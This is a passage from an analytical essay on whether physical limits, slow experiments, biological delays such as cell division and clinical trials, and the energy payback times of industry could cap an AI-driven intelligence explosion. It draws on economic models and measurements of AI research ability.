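At one doubling every two years, the 118 doublings would take 236 years. Sandberg also estimated how much growth remains by fitting S-shaped curves, which assume that growth ends, to the history of computing power. In the median fit, computing power had about 20 factors of ten, or 66 doublings, left to grow, and in 95% of the fits it had at least a factor of 100,000 left. These fits are a weak guide, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost the same wherever the curve levels off.

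Adding matter to a computer raises the total number of operations it can do but doesn't speed up a single chain of operations, because signals have farther to travel in a bigger computer. A machine that exchanged signals between all its parts every femtosecond, a millionth of a nanosecond, could be no more than 300 nanometres across. A ball of diamond that size has about 2.5 billion atoms. At one bit per atom, it could store about 300 megabytes, far too little for today's large AI models.

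These limits set a minimum delay for every software loop, provided that each round of improvement takes at least one step of computation in a machine with limited energy. The minimum is so low that it would hardly be noticeable until the very end. If everything else in Yudkowsky's four-year series worked instantly and its computers started at 5 gigahertz, they would reach the limit for molecules about ten minutes before the series was due to reach infinite speed. By then they would be 200,000 times as fast as at the start, and could do a year of today's step-by-step computing in under three minutes.

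## How much does research depend on slow steps?

A computer that did a year's calculations in three minutes would speed up research only as far as research consists of calculation. Amdahl's law, which limits what extra processors can do for a single computation, applies to whole projects too. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest takes as long as before, the project becomes

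S = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Take a project of 100 days in which 90% of the work becomes 1,000 times as fast. Those 90 days shrink to about two hours, but the other ten days remain, so the whole project is only 9.9 times as fast. The table gives the overall gain for other cases.

| Share of the work that speeds up | Sped up 10 times | Sped up 1,000 times | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
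| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 500 | 1,000 |

Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold gain from thinking 1,000 times as fast fits this formula if slow steps take up 1.9% of the work, or about one week in a year. That share may be roughly right for some kinds of software research, but many laboratory scientists spend far more of the year waiting for results.

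Amdahl's law assumes that the slow part stays the same size. But a researcher with a thousand times as long to think between experiments might need fewer experiments, and the law doesn't account for that.

### When thinking can replace trials

Economists describe this kind of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that keeps its costs down will use about σ% more thinking per experiment. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, put σ into a standard production function for AI research:

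F = (γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective research effort, K is the computing power available for experiments, and L is the amount of thinking done by people or machines. γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to experiments. At σ = 1, the formula becomes K^γ·L^(1−γ).

When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the term with L shrinks towards zero as thinking increases, and research effort approaches a fixed multiple of K. When σ is above 1, the exponent is positive and the term with L grows without limit. The next table shows research effort as thinking increases, with K fixed at 1 and both inputs weighted equally.

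| σ | 1,000 times as much thinking | 1,000,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | none |
| 2 | 266 | 250,500 | none |

At σ = 0.5 the formula is the same as Amdahl's law with half of the work sped up. In the row for 0.9, the ceiling of 512 rules out infinite speed but still allows an explosion by any ordinary standard, so a "bottleneck" need not prevent one.

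### Weak links in the wider economy

Weak-link models apply the same idea to a whole economy with many tasks. The usual example of a weak link is the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. In 2017 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled automation when σ between tasks is below 1. In their model, automated goods become so cheap that people spend a shrinking share of their income on them, and the tasks that machines cannot yet do increasingly limit growth. If machines could do everything, including research, output in the model can become infinite at a finite date.

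Jones and Tonetti (2026) fitted a model of this kind to US data in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. They found that, within individual tasks, machines' productivity has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than workers' productivity. Economies therefore gain by moving tasks from slowly improving people to quickly improving machines. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their talk, attributes around half of past growth to automation.

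Historical evidence gives the model some support. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes Jones's remark that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Software makes up about 2% of US output, so by Amdahl's law even infinitely productive software would make the economy only about 2% larger. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones concludes that growth will not accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

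How long that takes depends on the assumptions. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) reports that in an early version of Jones and Tonetti's work, AI made output 4% larger by 2040, and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, where every automated task improves like computer chips, growth reaches 13% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor, who reports that figure in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), expects at least 30%, mainly because of earlier automation.

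The bottlenecks in these models are mostly tasks that still need people. Such a bottleneck disappears once a machine can do the task, and how quickly that happens matters as much as σ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as poor substitutes for one another, but each 1% improvement in technology also shrinks the share that only humans can do. If that share shrinks fast enough, the remaining human tasks do not stop the feedback loop. Automating tasks does not remove physical delays, since a furnace heats no faster when a robot loads it. The model also leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments.

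### Computing time as the slow input in AI research

In AI research, experiments are usually training runs, and the slow input is computing time. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth of the research group Forethought judged it plausible that the software loop alone could set off an intelligence explosion if the returns to research, r, are above 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research, but says there is mixed evidence on whether computing power would be a bottleneck.

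Whitfill and Wu show how much depends on σ. They write the improvement of algorithms as

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·F(K, L)^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms and θ sets the overall speed. The exponent φ says whether better algorithms make further improvements easier or harder to find, and λ, at most 1, allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work. Once AIs do the thinking, L grows in proportion to A, because better algorithms let the same chips run more researchers. In this notation r is λ/(1 − φ). The example in the table uses φ = 0.5, λ = 0.6 and γ = 0.5, which gives r = 1.2.

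| Elasticity | Condition for explosive growth | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| σ above 1 | φ + λ > 1 | 1.1: explosive |
| σ = 1 | φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1 | 0.8: not explosive |
| σ below 1 | φ > 1 | 0.5: not explosive |

If σ = 1 and thinking and experiments are weighted equally, r would have to exceed 2, which is above all three central estimates. If σ is below 1, the loop requires φ above 1. But with φ above 1, a constant number of human researchers would eventually have produced an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible.

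They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that time, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives σ = 2.58, which means thinking and computing can easily replace each other.

But useful experiments grew along with the models, because a method that works in a small model may fail in one thousands of times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated σ by counting how many experiments near the size of the leading models a company could afford. These experiments became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra thinking achieves nothing without extra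 experiments.

Neither estimate deserves much weight. For the first, companies may have bought more chips because bigger models turned out to work so well, which would make substitution look easier than it is in a regression on prices. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company used a third as much computing for research as for training, a ratio from a press report on OpenAI in 2024. That assumption makes the number of large experiments constant, so there is very little evidence behind the estimate.

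The difference between the two versions suggests measuring how well small experiments predict the results of large models. If they predict them well, a company can run many more experiments, because each needs less computing. A fixed reduction in computing per experiment does not change the conditions above, but if better thinking kept reducing the computing needed for each discovery, thought would be replacing trials after all.

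### What TasteVal measured

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested this directly in *TasteVal*. They use "research taste" to mean the ability to choose worthwhile problems, design experiments and interpret the results, but they measured only the last two.

The AI under test decided which experiments to run in each of eight open-ended tasks, such as choosing training text or protecting a model from hostile prompts. A second AI, the same one in every run, wrote all the code, carried out the experiments and reported the results. Each run was limited to 40 hours on a single H100 chip and 120 hours of elapsed time. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, many of them from leading laboratories, who worked with the same coding AI under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best of their attempts was used to judge the AI's results.

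Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. On average, that is equivalent to reaching the best expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. Each run cost $282, against $9,123 for a human. Every run used one chip and did one experiment at a time, so the gain is a shorter wait, which a company could not have achieved simply by renting more chips.

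This is good evidence that better judgement can replace *some* trials, but much weaker evidence about σ, because a gain of 2.3 would fit a ceiling of ten as well as no ceiling. To tell which is true, researchers would have to keep increasing the thinking while holding the experiments fixed.

Jaffe and Sherburn did something like this on a small scale. They made an older model, Opus 5.0, keep working between experiments until it had produced at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. It wrote down numerical predictions in advance and listed the conditions under which it would abandon an experiment. It was 1.38 times as efficient as the same model at its ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more, but the confidence interval for the efficiency ratio (0.86 to 2.18) includes no gain.

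The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Their final scores, regardless of how much computing they use, have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Models are getting much faster at reaching a good expert's results, but only gradually better at exceeding them.

A researcher who could predict every result would not need experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments from their descriptions and earlier results. The best models have closed half the gap between the error of a naive guess and the smallest error that random variation allows, and on the current trend they would close 90% of it by October 2030. This may be their most important measurement for the argument about infinite speed, because it tracks how far the need for experiments is shrinking.

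There are reasons to doubt that the need for trials will disappear at the frontier. Jaffe and Sherburn's experiments were small and mostly of familiar kinds. Among the models' 540 official submissions, they found none with a structural component that was new to the literature. None of the human submissions had one either, so the models were no less inventive than the experts on this test. *Research is exploration* argues that taste is itself learned from experiments and becomes outdated as a field changes. If so, a model that skips a trial is relying on what was learned from earlier ones, and it will need new trials when it reaches new kinds of questions.

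In real research, the scoring method is often hidden. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid it in four of the tasks, efficiency also roughly halved, although with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant.

Such gains might make the software loop self-sustaining. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, lists human labour, training data and several uses of computing power as possible bottlenecks. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the paper finds that the loop sustains itself if each extra point on a general index of AI ability raises research effort by about 15%. Cunningham and colleagues put the present figure at 9%, without counting better taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that taste makes each unit of experimental computing about 15% more productive per index point. In a fully automated laboratory, this would make the loop self-sustaining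 over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider. If a third of research spending still went to people and more than about 30% went to experiments, the loop would not be self-sustaining anywhere in that range.

Jaffe and Sherburn also put their trend into a model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With it, the model gives an 88% chance, up from 51%, that taste alone makes each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes that skill at choosing problems improves as quickly as skill at choosing experiments, and nobody has measured whether it does.

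### Mathematics and the wider economy

If slow experiments hold research back, AI should have its largest effect in mathematics, which needs no laboratory. The effect there has been large. By the count in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems were solved in the six months to early December 2026. That is sixteen times the pace of the best previous year, when four were solved. An OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours, according to *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026). In October the company published results on 372 of the 4,000 problems it had posed. These took about three hours of ordinary computing each on average, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

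The economy shows nothing comparable. In the third quarter of 2026, US output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). At that rate it doubles in 33 years. Productivity has grown faster since late 2019 (2.2% a year) than in the previous business cycle (1.5%). But Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* (2026) gives revised growth of 3.2% for 2024 and 2.3% for 2025, so growth did not speed up in the latest year.

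Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* draws the natural conclusion that physics and laboratory science are safer from AI than mathematics because experiments ultimately settle which claims are correct, but there are other explanations for the contrast.

**Ease of checking.** A computer can check a formal proof, which gives an AI a clear signal of success and saves people from checking the proof by hand. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* describes how Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, on a Friday in November. The proof was 17 million lines of code, and by Saturday independent mathematicians had used several checking programs to confirm that every step was valid. The mathematicians were still working through a rival 900-page draft, written without AI, that its author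 had shared months before.

Zvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Yudkowsky, who expects the same methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". In a laboratory science, testing an answer means running the slow trial, so the two explanations predict much the same thing. Their predictions differ for subjects such as history, which need no new experiments but where nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is right. If AI advances slowly there too, physical delay cannot be the reason. The TasteVal runs with hidden scoring are a little evidence that difficulty in checking answers matters, since the models did worse even though the experiments took no longer than before.

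Even a very useful discovery takes time to reach factories and offices. Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, writes in *The Mathocalypse* that he knows of no direct practical use so far for any of OpenAI's October results, though he expects some to follow once people understand the ideas. The productivity figures also end in September, before OpenAI's October release and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so bottlenecks aren't needed to explain why those two results had not raised output.

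The comparison uses two different kinds of measurement, a count of famous problems and an average over millions of businesses. A theorem given away for free adds nothing to measured output, and a list of well-known conjectures is a poor measure of how much mathematics as a whole has advanced. Better statistics might add about a percentage point to productivity growth, but they would not turn 2% into anything like a sixteenfold acceleration.

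Adoption lags alone could explain most of the contrast, so the contrast is weak evidence that physical trials are what holds the rest of research back. It does show that progress can speed up sharply where no trial is needed. A fairer comparison would look at discoveries in laboratories where machines already plan the experiments and handle the materials.

### Laboratories that run themselves

Chemists and materials scientists have built several such laboratories. In 2020 a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool searched for a better mixture for producing hydrogen from water using light. Software used the results of each batch of samples to choose the next. The robot did 688 experiments in eight days, an average of one every 17 minutes, and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started with. The average was this short only because the robot worked on many samples at once,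 and each one took longer than 17 minutes to go from mixing to measurement.

The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders in furnaces. In 2023 its builders reported that it had tried 355 recipes in 17 days and made 41 of 58 target compounds. Other chemists disputed the results, arguing that the software had analyzed X-ray measurements incorrectly and that the compounds were not new. Automation had sped up the trials more than the checking, whereas in mathematics the Lean programming language mainly sped up the checking.

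A group at North Carolina State University removed another wait in 2025. Similar automated systems had sent a mixture through a thin tube, let it react and then measured it. Each experiment could take up to an hour. The new system changes the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half second, so each reading captures slightly different conditions. It collects at least ten times as much data as the earlier systems, although the chemical reaction runs no faster.

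All three laboratories gained by removing idle time or running trials in parallel, and such gains are limited. Suppose making and testing an alloy takes a week, with six days spent waiting for people and one day spent heating and cooling. Robots that never stop can make the cycle seven times as fast, but even a smarter AI can't make it any faster without changing the process. It might use thinner samples, which heat through faster, until some other step, perhaps the growth of crystals in the metal, limits the speed.

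## Biological delays: cells, bodies and clinical trials

Doctors testing a treatment for a slow disease have to wait for the disease to progress, whereas a metallurgist can speed up an experiment by using a thinner sample. Recruitment, funding and paperwork add years that the biology does not require. These delays do not slow software or chip development, but they limit how soon patients could benefit from faster machines.

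### How fast cells can divide

The doubling times in this table come from Asimov Press' *Breaking the Speed Limit on Cell Division*. The last column shows how long 20 doublings, enough for a millionfold increase, take in ideal conditions.

| Cell | Doubling time | Millionfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium | 9.4 minutes | 3 hours |
| *E. coli*, the usual laboratory bacterium | 20 minutes | 7 hours |
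| HeLa, a line of human cancer cells | 17 hours | 14 days |
| Normal human cells, at their fastest | about 23 hours | 19 days |
| The tuberculosis bacterium | 24 hours | 20 days |

A cell has to copy its DNA before it divides, but copying time is not the main limit on how often fast-growing bacteria divide. *E. coli* takes 40 minutes to copy its DNA and still divides every 20, because it starts the next copy before finishing the last one.

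The tighter limit comes from ribosomes, the molecular machines that build all of a cell's proteins, including those in new ribosomes. *What do the fundamental constants of physics tell us about life?* (Mehta and Kondev, 2025) puts the proteins of one bacterial ribosome at about 7,400 links between amino acids. The fastest known ribosomes add about 20 amino acids a second, so each needs about six minutes to make the proteins for another. Having more ribosomes does not shorten this time, because the cell has to copy those too. A cell that used half its ribosomes to make other proteins would need about 12 minutes to make a second set of ribosomal proteins.

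Asimov Press reports that the gut bacterium *Clostridium perfringens* doubles in about six minutes, but Mehta and Kondev treat the ten-minute doubling time of *V. natriegens* as the record. The ten-minute figure is easier to believe, because a cell that doubled in six minutes could make little besides ribosomes.

Mehta and Kondev also tried to calculate the minimum doubling time from basic physics. The result depends enormously on the height of the energy barrier that molecules must get over before they react. A barrier of 0.4 electronvolts gives a minimum of 10 seconds, 0.5 gives 8 minutes, and 1 gives over 3,000 years. The six-minute minimum therefore applies to the ribosomes that happened to evolve, and other machinery might be faster.

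About 27 of the 50 proteins in a bacterial ribosome differ enough between branches of life that they may be dispensable. Leaving them out would roughly halve the time needed to make a ribosome, but nobody has tested a ribosome without them. Stripping down whole cells has so far made them slower. For example, the latest version of one minimal bacterium takes twice as long to divide as its predecessors.

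Cell growth limits the speed of much laboratory work. To copy a modified piece of DNA, biologists usually put it into *E. coli*, wait at least 14 hours for colonies to appear, and then grow a colony in liquid for another day. With the remaining steps, a round takes at least three days. Growth takes about 38 hours of this, and robots working through the night could save some of the remaining time. A faster-growing bacterium, *V. natriegens*, forms colonies in six hours. For some purposes, researchers can copy the DNA in a test tube without cells in an hour or two, but they still need cells to study how human cells behave.

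### A drug from target to approval

The development of zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, shows which stages of drug development take years. The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme that drives inflammation. The dates up to 2022 come from LifeSciVC's *Takeda Acquires Nimbus’ Tyk2 Autoimmune Program* (2022), written by a co-founder of Nimbus Therapeutics, which developed the drug. The later dates come from Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) and from Takeda, the Japanese company that bought the drug.

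| Stage | Dates | Length | Time each patient was treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery and animal tests | autumn 2011 to November 2019 | 8 years | |
| First human trials | November 2019 to August 2021 | 21 months | 28 days |
| Medium-sized trial (phase 2b) | August 2021 to November 2022 | 15 months | 12 weeks |
| Sale of the drug and large trials (phase 3) | November 2022 to December 2025 | 37 months | 16 weeks to the main result, 52 in all |
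| Application and review | December 2025 to early 2027 | about 14 months | |

If US regulators decide on schedule, the whole process will have taken about fifteen and a half years. Having a flawless molecule in 2011 would have saved the first eight years, but made the project only about twice as fast. The treatment periods add up to just 68 weeks, less than a fifth of the time since the first human trials. Most of the rest went on recruiting patients, preparing trials, analysing data, selling the drug and getting permission, and the pandemic added some delay.

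In Dermatology Times' *AI-Driven Chemistry*, Takeda's programme head describes the drug's design as AI-assisted, but most of the computing was physics-based simulation. *Design of a highly selective, allosteric, picomolar TYK2 inhibitor*, by Schrödinger, the software company that ran the simulations, reports that the software scored 4,000 possible molecules for the first part of the enzyme that the team targeted. Chemists made only 46 of them, and nine met the requirements. The team later switched to another part of the enzyme, where a drug could more easily avoid affecting similar enzymes, and had its final candidate within two years. Laboratory work at a rival company, Bristol Myers Squibb, had helped to show that the second site was better, which faster scoring of molecules for the first site would not have revealed.

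AI played a larger part in developing rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which gradually scars the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from the target to a candidate drug took roughly 18 months. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* says the first human trial came 30 months after the project began. The company now averages 13 months from starting a project to choosing a candidate, compared with an industry average of two and a half to four years.

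The next stages were less unusual. A trial of 71 patients began in June 2023. Recruitment at 22 sites took nine months, each patient took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks, and the last patient finished in August 2024. With ten times as many hospitals, recruitment might have taken a month, but treatment would still have taken 12 weeks. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reported that lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20 on placebo. One group had 18 patients and the other had 17, so the uncertainty was large and the confidence intervals overlapped.

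The large trial did not start until September 2026. Insilico Medicine (2026) plans to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. AI has therefore shortened the search for a drug by perhaps two years but has had little visible effect on later stages. It could still help a lot by choosing better candidates, since roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. Amodei's tenfold acceleration of biology depends more on such improvements and on running many projects in parallel than on designing each molecule faster.

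### Waiting for cancers to appear

A computer can read a breast scan almost immediately, but finding out whether its reading helps patients takes years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas.

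The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. They tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening. The results were:

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000 women) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000 women) |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
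| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the true effect could lie anywhere between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. This met the trial's goal of showing that AI was no more than 20% worse, but does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The increase in cancers found at screening was statistically significant.

Enrolment took 20 months, from April 2021 to December 2022. The last women to enrol then needed two years of follow-up, and the results appeared 13 months after that, in January 2026. More clinics could have shortened enrolment and faster analysis could have sped up publication, but nobody can count the cancers that appear in the second year after a scan until that year has passed.

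Meanwhile, a newer version of the software came out. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the newer version with the trial's version, using old Norwegian scans. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%, but was no better at flagging interval cancers. A new version can be tested on old scans within days, because the years of follow-up have already passed. But these tests can't show how radiologists would act on the software's advice, or whether finding more cancers would spare women from worse ones later.

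### How the COVID-19 vaccines took less than a year

A new vaccine normally takes ten years or more. Chinese authorities shared the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus around 11 January 2020, and Americans received their first vaccinations outside trials on 14 December. By the end of 2020, at least ten vaccines had some form of authorisation, according to *How manufacturing won or lost the COVID-19 vaccine race*.

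Design took up only a tiny part of this time. *The immunology of SARS-CoV-2 infections and vaccines* reports that scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled on their vaccine's sequence two days after the virus's sequence became available. The first volunteer received the vaccine 63 days later. An infinitely fast designer would have saved those two days. The quick start relied on years of earlier research into related viruses, which had identified the best part of the virus to target.

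GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by the US Congress's auditors, describes how companies saved time afterwards by combining trial phases or running them concurrently, doing some animal studies during human trials, and starting large-scale production before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The US government had committed about $13 billion by the end of 2020, so a failed vaccine would not have ruined its maker. Most of the decade that vaccine development usually takes was therefore spent on procedure, in particular waiting for one stage to succeed before paying for the next.

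The Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine trial still involved some waits. Participants received two doses 21 days apart, and infections counted only from a week after the second, so no participant could contribute to the main result for four weeks. Regulators also wanted about two months of safety monitoring. The trial had 43,548 volunteers at 152 sites, according to *From Bench to the Clinic*. *Practical handling of allergic reactions to COVID-19 vaccines* reports that in the main analysis there were eight COVID-19 cases among vaccinated people and 162 among those who had received a placebo. These cases accumulated quickly because the virus was widespread. If it had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as many people or ten times as long to collect the same number of cases.

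The vaccine trials could finish in months because infections happen quickly and the immune system responds within weeks. The same funding and organisation would not have shortened the two years of follow-up in Sweden's screening trial.

### Substitutes for long trials

Doctors can often measure something earlier than the outcome they care about. In one of zasocitinib's large trials, 17% of patients on the drug had improved by at least 75% after four weeks, compared with 4% on placebo. By week 16, the figures were 71% and 12%. The early measurement correctly showed that the drug worked but greatly understated how well. Similarly, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* reported the cancers that extra scans had found, long before there could be results for the trial's main outcome, advanced cancer, which needs 27 months of follow-up.

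An early measure can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. A large trial then found that the drugs increased deaths. To validate an early measure, researchers need completed trials that recorded both the measure and the final outcome, preferably for several kinds of drug. In the rentosertib trial, a blood protein linked to scarring fell as lung capacity improved, so it is a candidate for an early measure. The new 52-week trial could test whether such early changes predict slower decline, though a trial of one drug would not show that the marker works for others.

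Larger trials don't need such validation, and they can replace some waiting when the outcome is a rare event. The Swedish trial would have needed about 1.2 million women to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true 12% reduction in interval cancers. Recruiting them all at once would have answered the question in the same two years. But observing a million patients for a month doesn't show what happens in the twelfth month, and many rare diseases don't have enough patients for even a modest trial.

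Simulated cells and patients could in principle run faster than real ones. In 2025, researchers in Heidelberg tested seven deep-learning models on predicting how changing one or two genes affects the activity of the others. None beat very simple rules, such as adding up the effects of the two changes. Later models may well do better, but validating them would require many experiments on cells and genes absent from their training data. For now, simulated patients are more useful as partial substitutes for a control group, since a model can estimate how each patient would have fared without treatment. Trials can then recruit fewer people, but the real patients still have to take the drug for as long as before. This works only for diseases whose usual course is already well recorded.

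Organ chips are small devices in which living human cells grow in channels with flowing fluid. In April 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration announced plans to replace many animal tests of antibody drugs with methods such as organ chips and computer models. In an earlier test on 27 drugs, liver chips identified 87% of those known to harm human livers and flagged none of the safe ones. The chips could save months before human trials begin and stop some dangerous drugs from reaching patients. But they do not speed up the cells' biology, so a chip that lasts a few weeks cannot show damage that takes two years to develop. Validating the chips also depends on past human trials to establish which drugs are harmful or safe.

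Human challenge trials remove the wait for natural infection by infecting volunteers on purpose. US regulators approved a cholera vaccine in 2016 largely because it protected 90% of volunteers infected ten days after vaccination, and 80% after three months. A challenge trial of a typhoid vaccine put its protection at 55% or 87%, depending on how researchers defined the disease, and a later field trial of about 20,000 children in Nepal found 82%. The challenge trial was useful, but the field trial was needed to show which definition gave the closer estimate.

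Preparing a challenge trial takes time as well. The first COVID-19 challenge trial did not infect volunteers until March 2021, after vaccination had begun, because researchers had to produce a suitable virus and work out a safe dose. Such trials also use small groups of healthy, mostly young adults, so they cannot reveal rare side effects or show how well a vaccine protects frail people. They are hard to justify for diseases that doctors cannot treat, and impossible for most non-infectious diseases.

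### Ageing and other slow outcomes

There is no reliable shortcut for testing treatments meant to slow ageing. The most popular candidate is the ageing clock, a model that estimates how old a body is from blood proteins or chemical marks on DNA. Insilico Medicine says a 2026 study found that rentosertib lowered biological age on six such clocks. But nobody has shown that people live longer when a drug lowers their score. To show this, researchers would have to run the kind of trial the clocks are meant to replace, following treated people until enough of them became ill or died.

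The wait is hard to avoid because a drug that slows ageing barely changes the risk of dying at first. An adult's risk of dying doubles about every eight years. If a drug made people age 10% more slowly, after one year they would be biologically about five weeks younger than without it, and their risk of dying would be only 0.9% lower. After ten years they would be a year younger, and the risk would be 8% lower. For a four-in-five chance of success, a trial would have to record about 420,000 deaths to detect the one-year effect and 4,200 to detect the ten-year effect. If 1% of participants died each year, the trial would need about 42 million people to detect the one-year effect over the following year.

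Larger trials could therefore shorten the wait even here, but cutting treatment time tenfold requires recording a hundred times as many deaths. The planned TAME trial of the diabetes drug metformin would follow 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 for about six years and count the first serious age-related disease as well as deaths. It could show whether treatment late in life helps, but not what forty years of treatment from the age of thirty would do.

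A treatment that repaired damage would be much easier to test than one that slowed it, because patients might regain lung capacity or eyesight within weeks. AI could speed up the search for such treatments without having to predict lifespans. Late harms would still take just as long to appear. From the 1940s until 1971, American doctors gave pregnant women the synthetic hormone DES to prevent miscarriages. Some of the women's daughters developed a rare cancer, typically in their teens or twenties, which no trial that ended at birth could have detected.

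## How fast could machines and power plants copy themselves?

Better technology could shorten delays in manufacturing much more than delays in medicine, because manufacturing doesn't depend on how fast patients age. Binder estimates in AI Frontiers that a fully automated economy using present-day methods would double about once a year. In the fourth part of his series on automated industry, published in June 2026, he asks how much faster it could grow after decades of better engineering, starting with the energy supply.

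### Payback time as a speed limit

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules of energy to make and delivers 10 megajoules a day. Its payback time is ten days. If all its output goes into making more panels, each panel pays for a tenth of another one every day, so the number of panels cannot grow faster than 10% a day. In general, a power supply with payback time T can grow at a rate of at most

g = 1/T,

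so it needs at least 0.693·T to double. For these panels that is about a week, even if labour is free and the factories cost nothing.

The same limit applies to any product that goes into making more of itself. Steelworks contain steel, and factories use machine tools to build machine tools. Binder calculated this limit for each US industry. For steel, it is the time steelworks need to make all the steel that goes, directly or through suppliers, into building the same capacity again. He assumed that robots do all the work, plants run day and night, and nobody builds offices or canteens.

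| Industry | Payback time with today's energy mix | Payback time with solar electricity instead of fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electricity | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| *Doubling time of the whole economy* | *7 months* | *17 months* |

Energy has the longest payback time in both columns, by a wide margin with today's solar panels. But the economy grows more slowly than any single row would allow, because new factories need all of these products at once. If energy were free, the doubling time in the first column would fall only from about seven months to five and a half. Very fast growth therefore needs quicker ways of supplying energy and of making everything else.

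### The least energy a material can cost

Every kilogram of material in a power plant takes energy to make, and thermodynamics sets a minimum. Iron ore, for example, is iron bound to oxygen, and separating them takes a certain amount of energy however clever the process. Chemists calculate this minimum, the Gibbs free energy, from standard tables. Binder uses these figures:

| Material | Energy used today (MJ/kg) | Thermodynamic minimum (MJ/kg) |
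|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Silicon for power electronics | 66 | 8 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |

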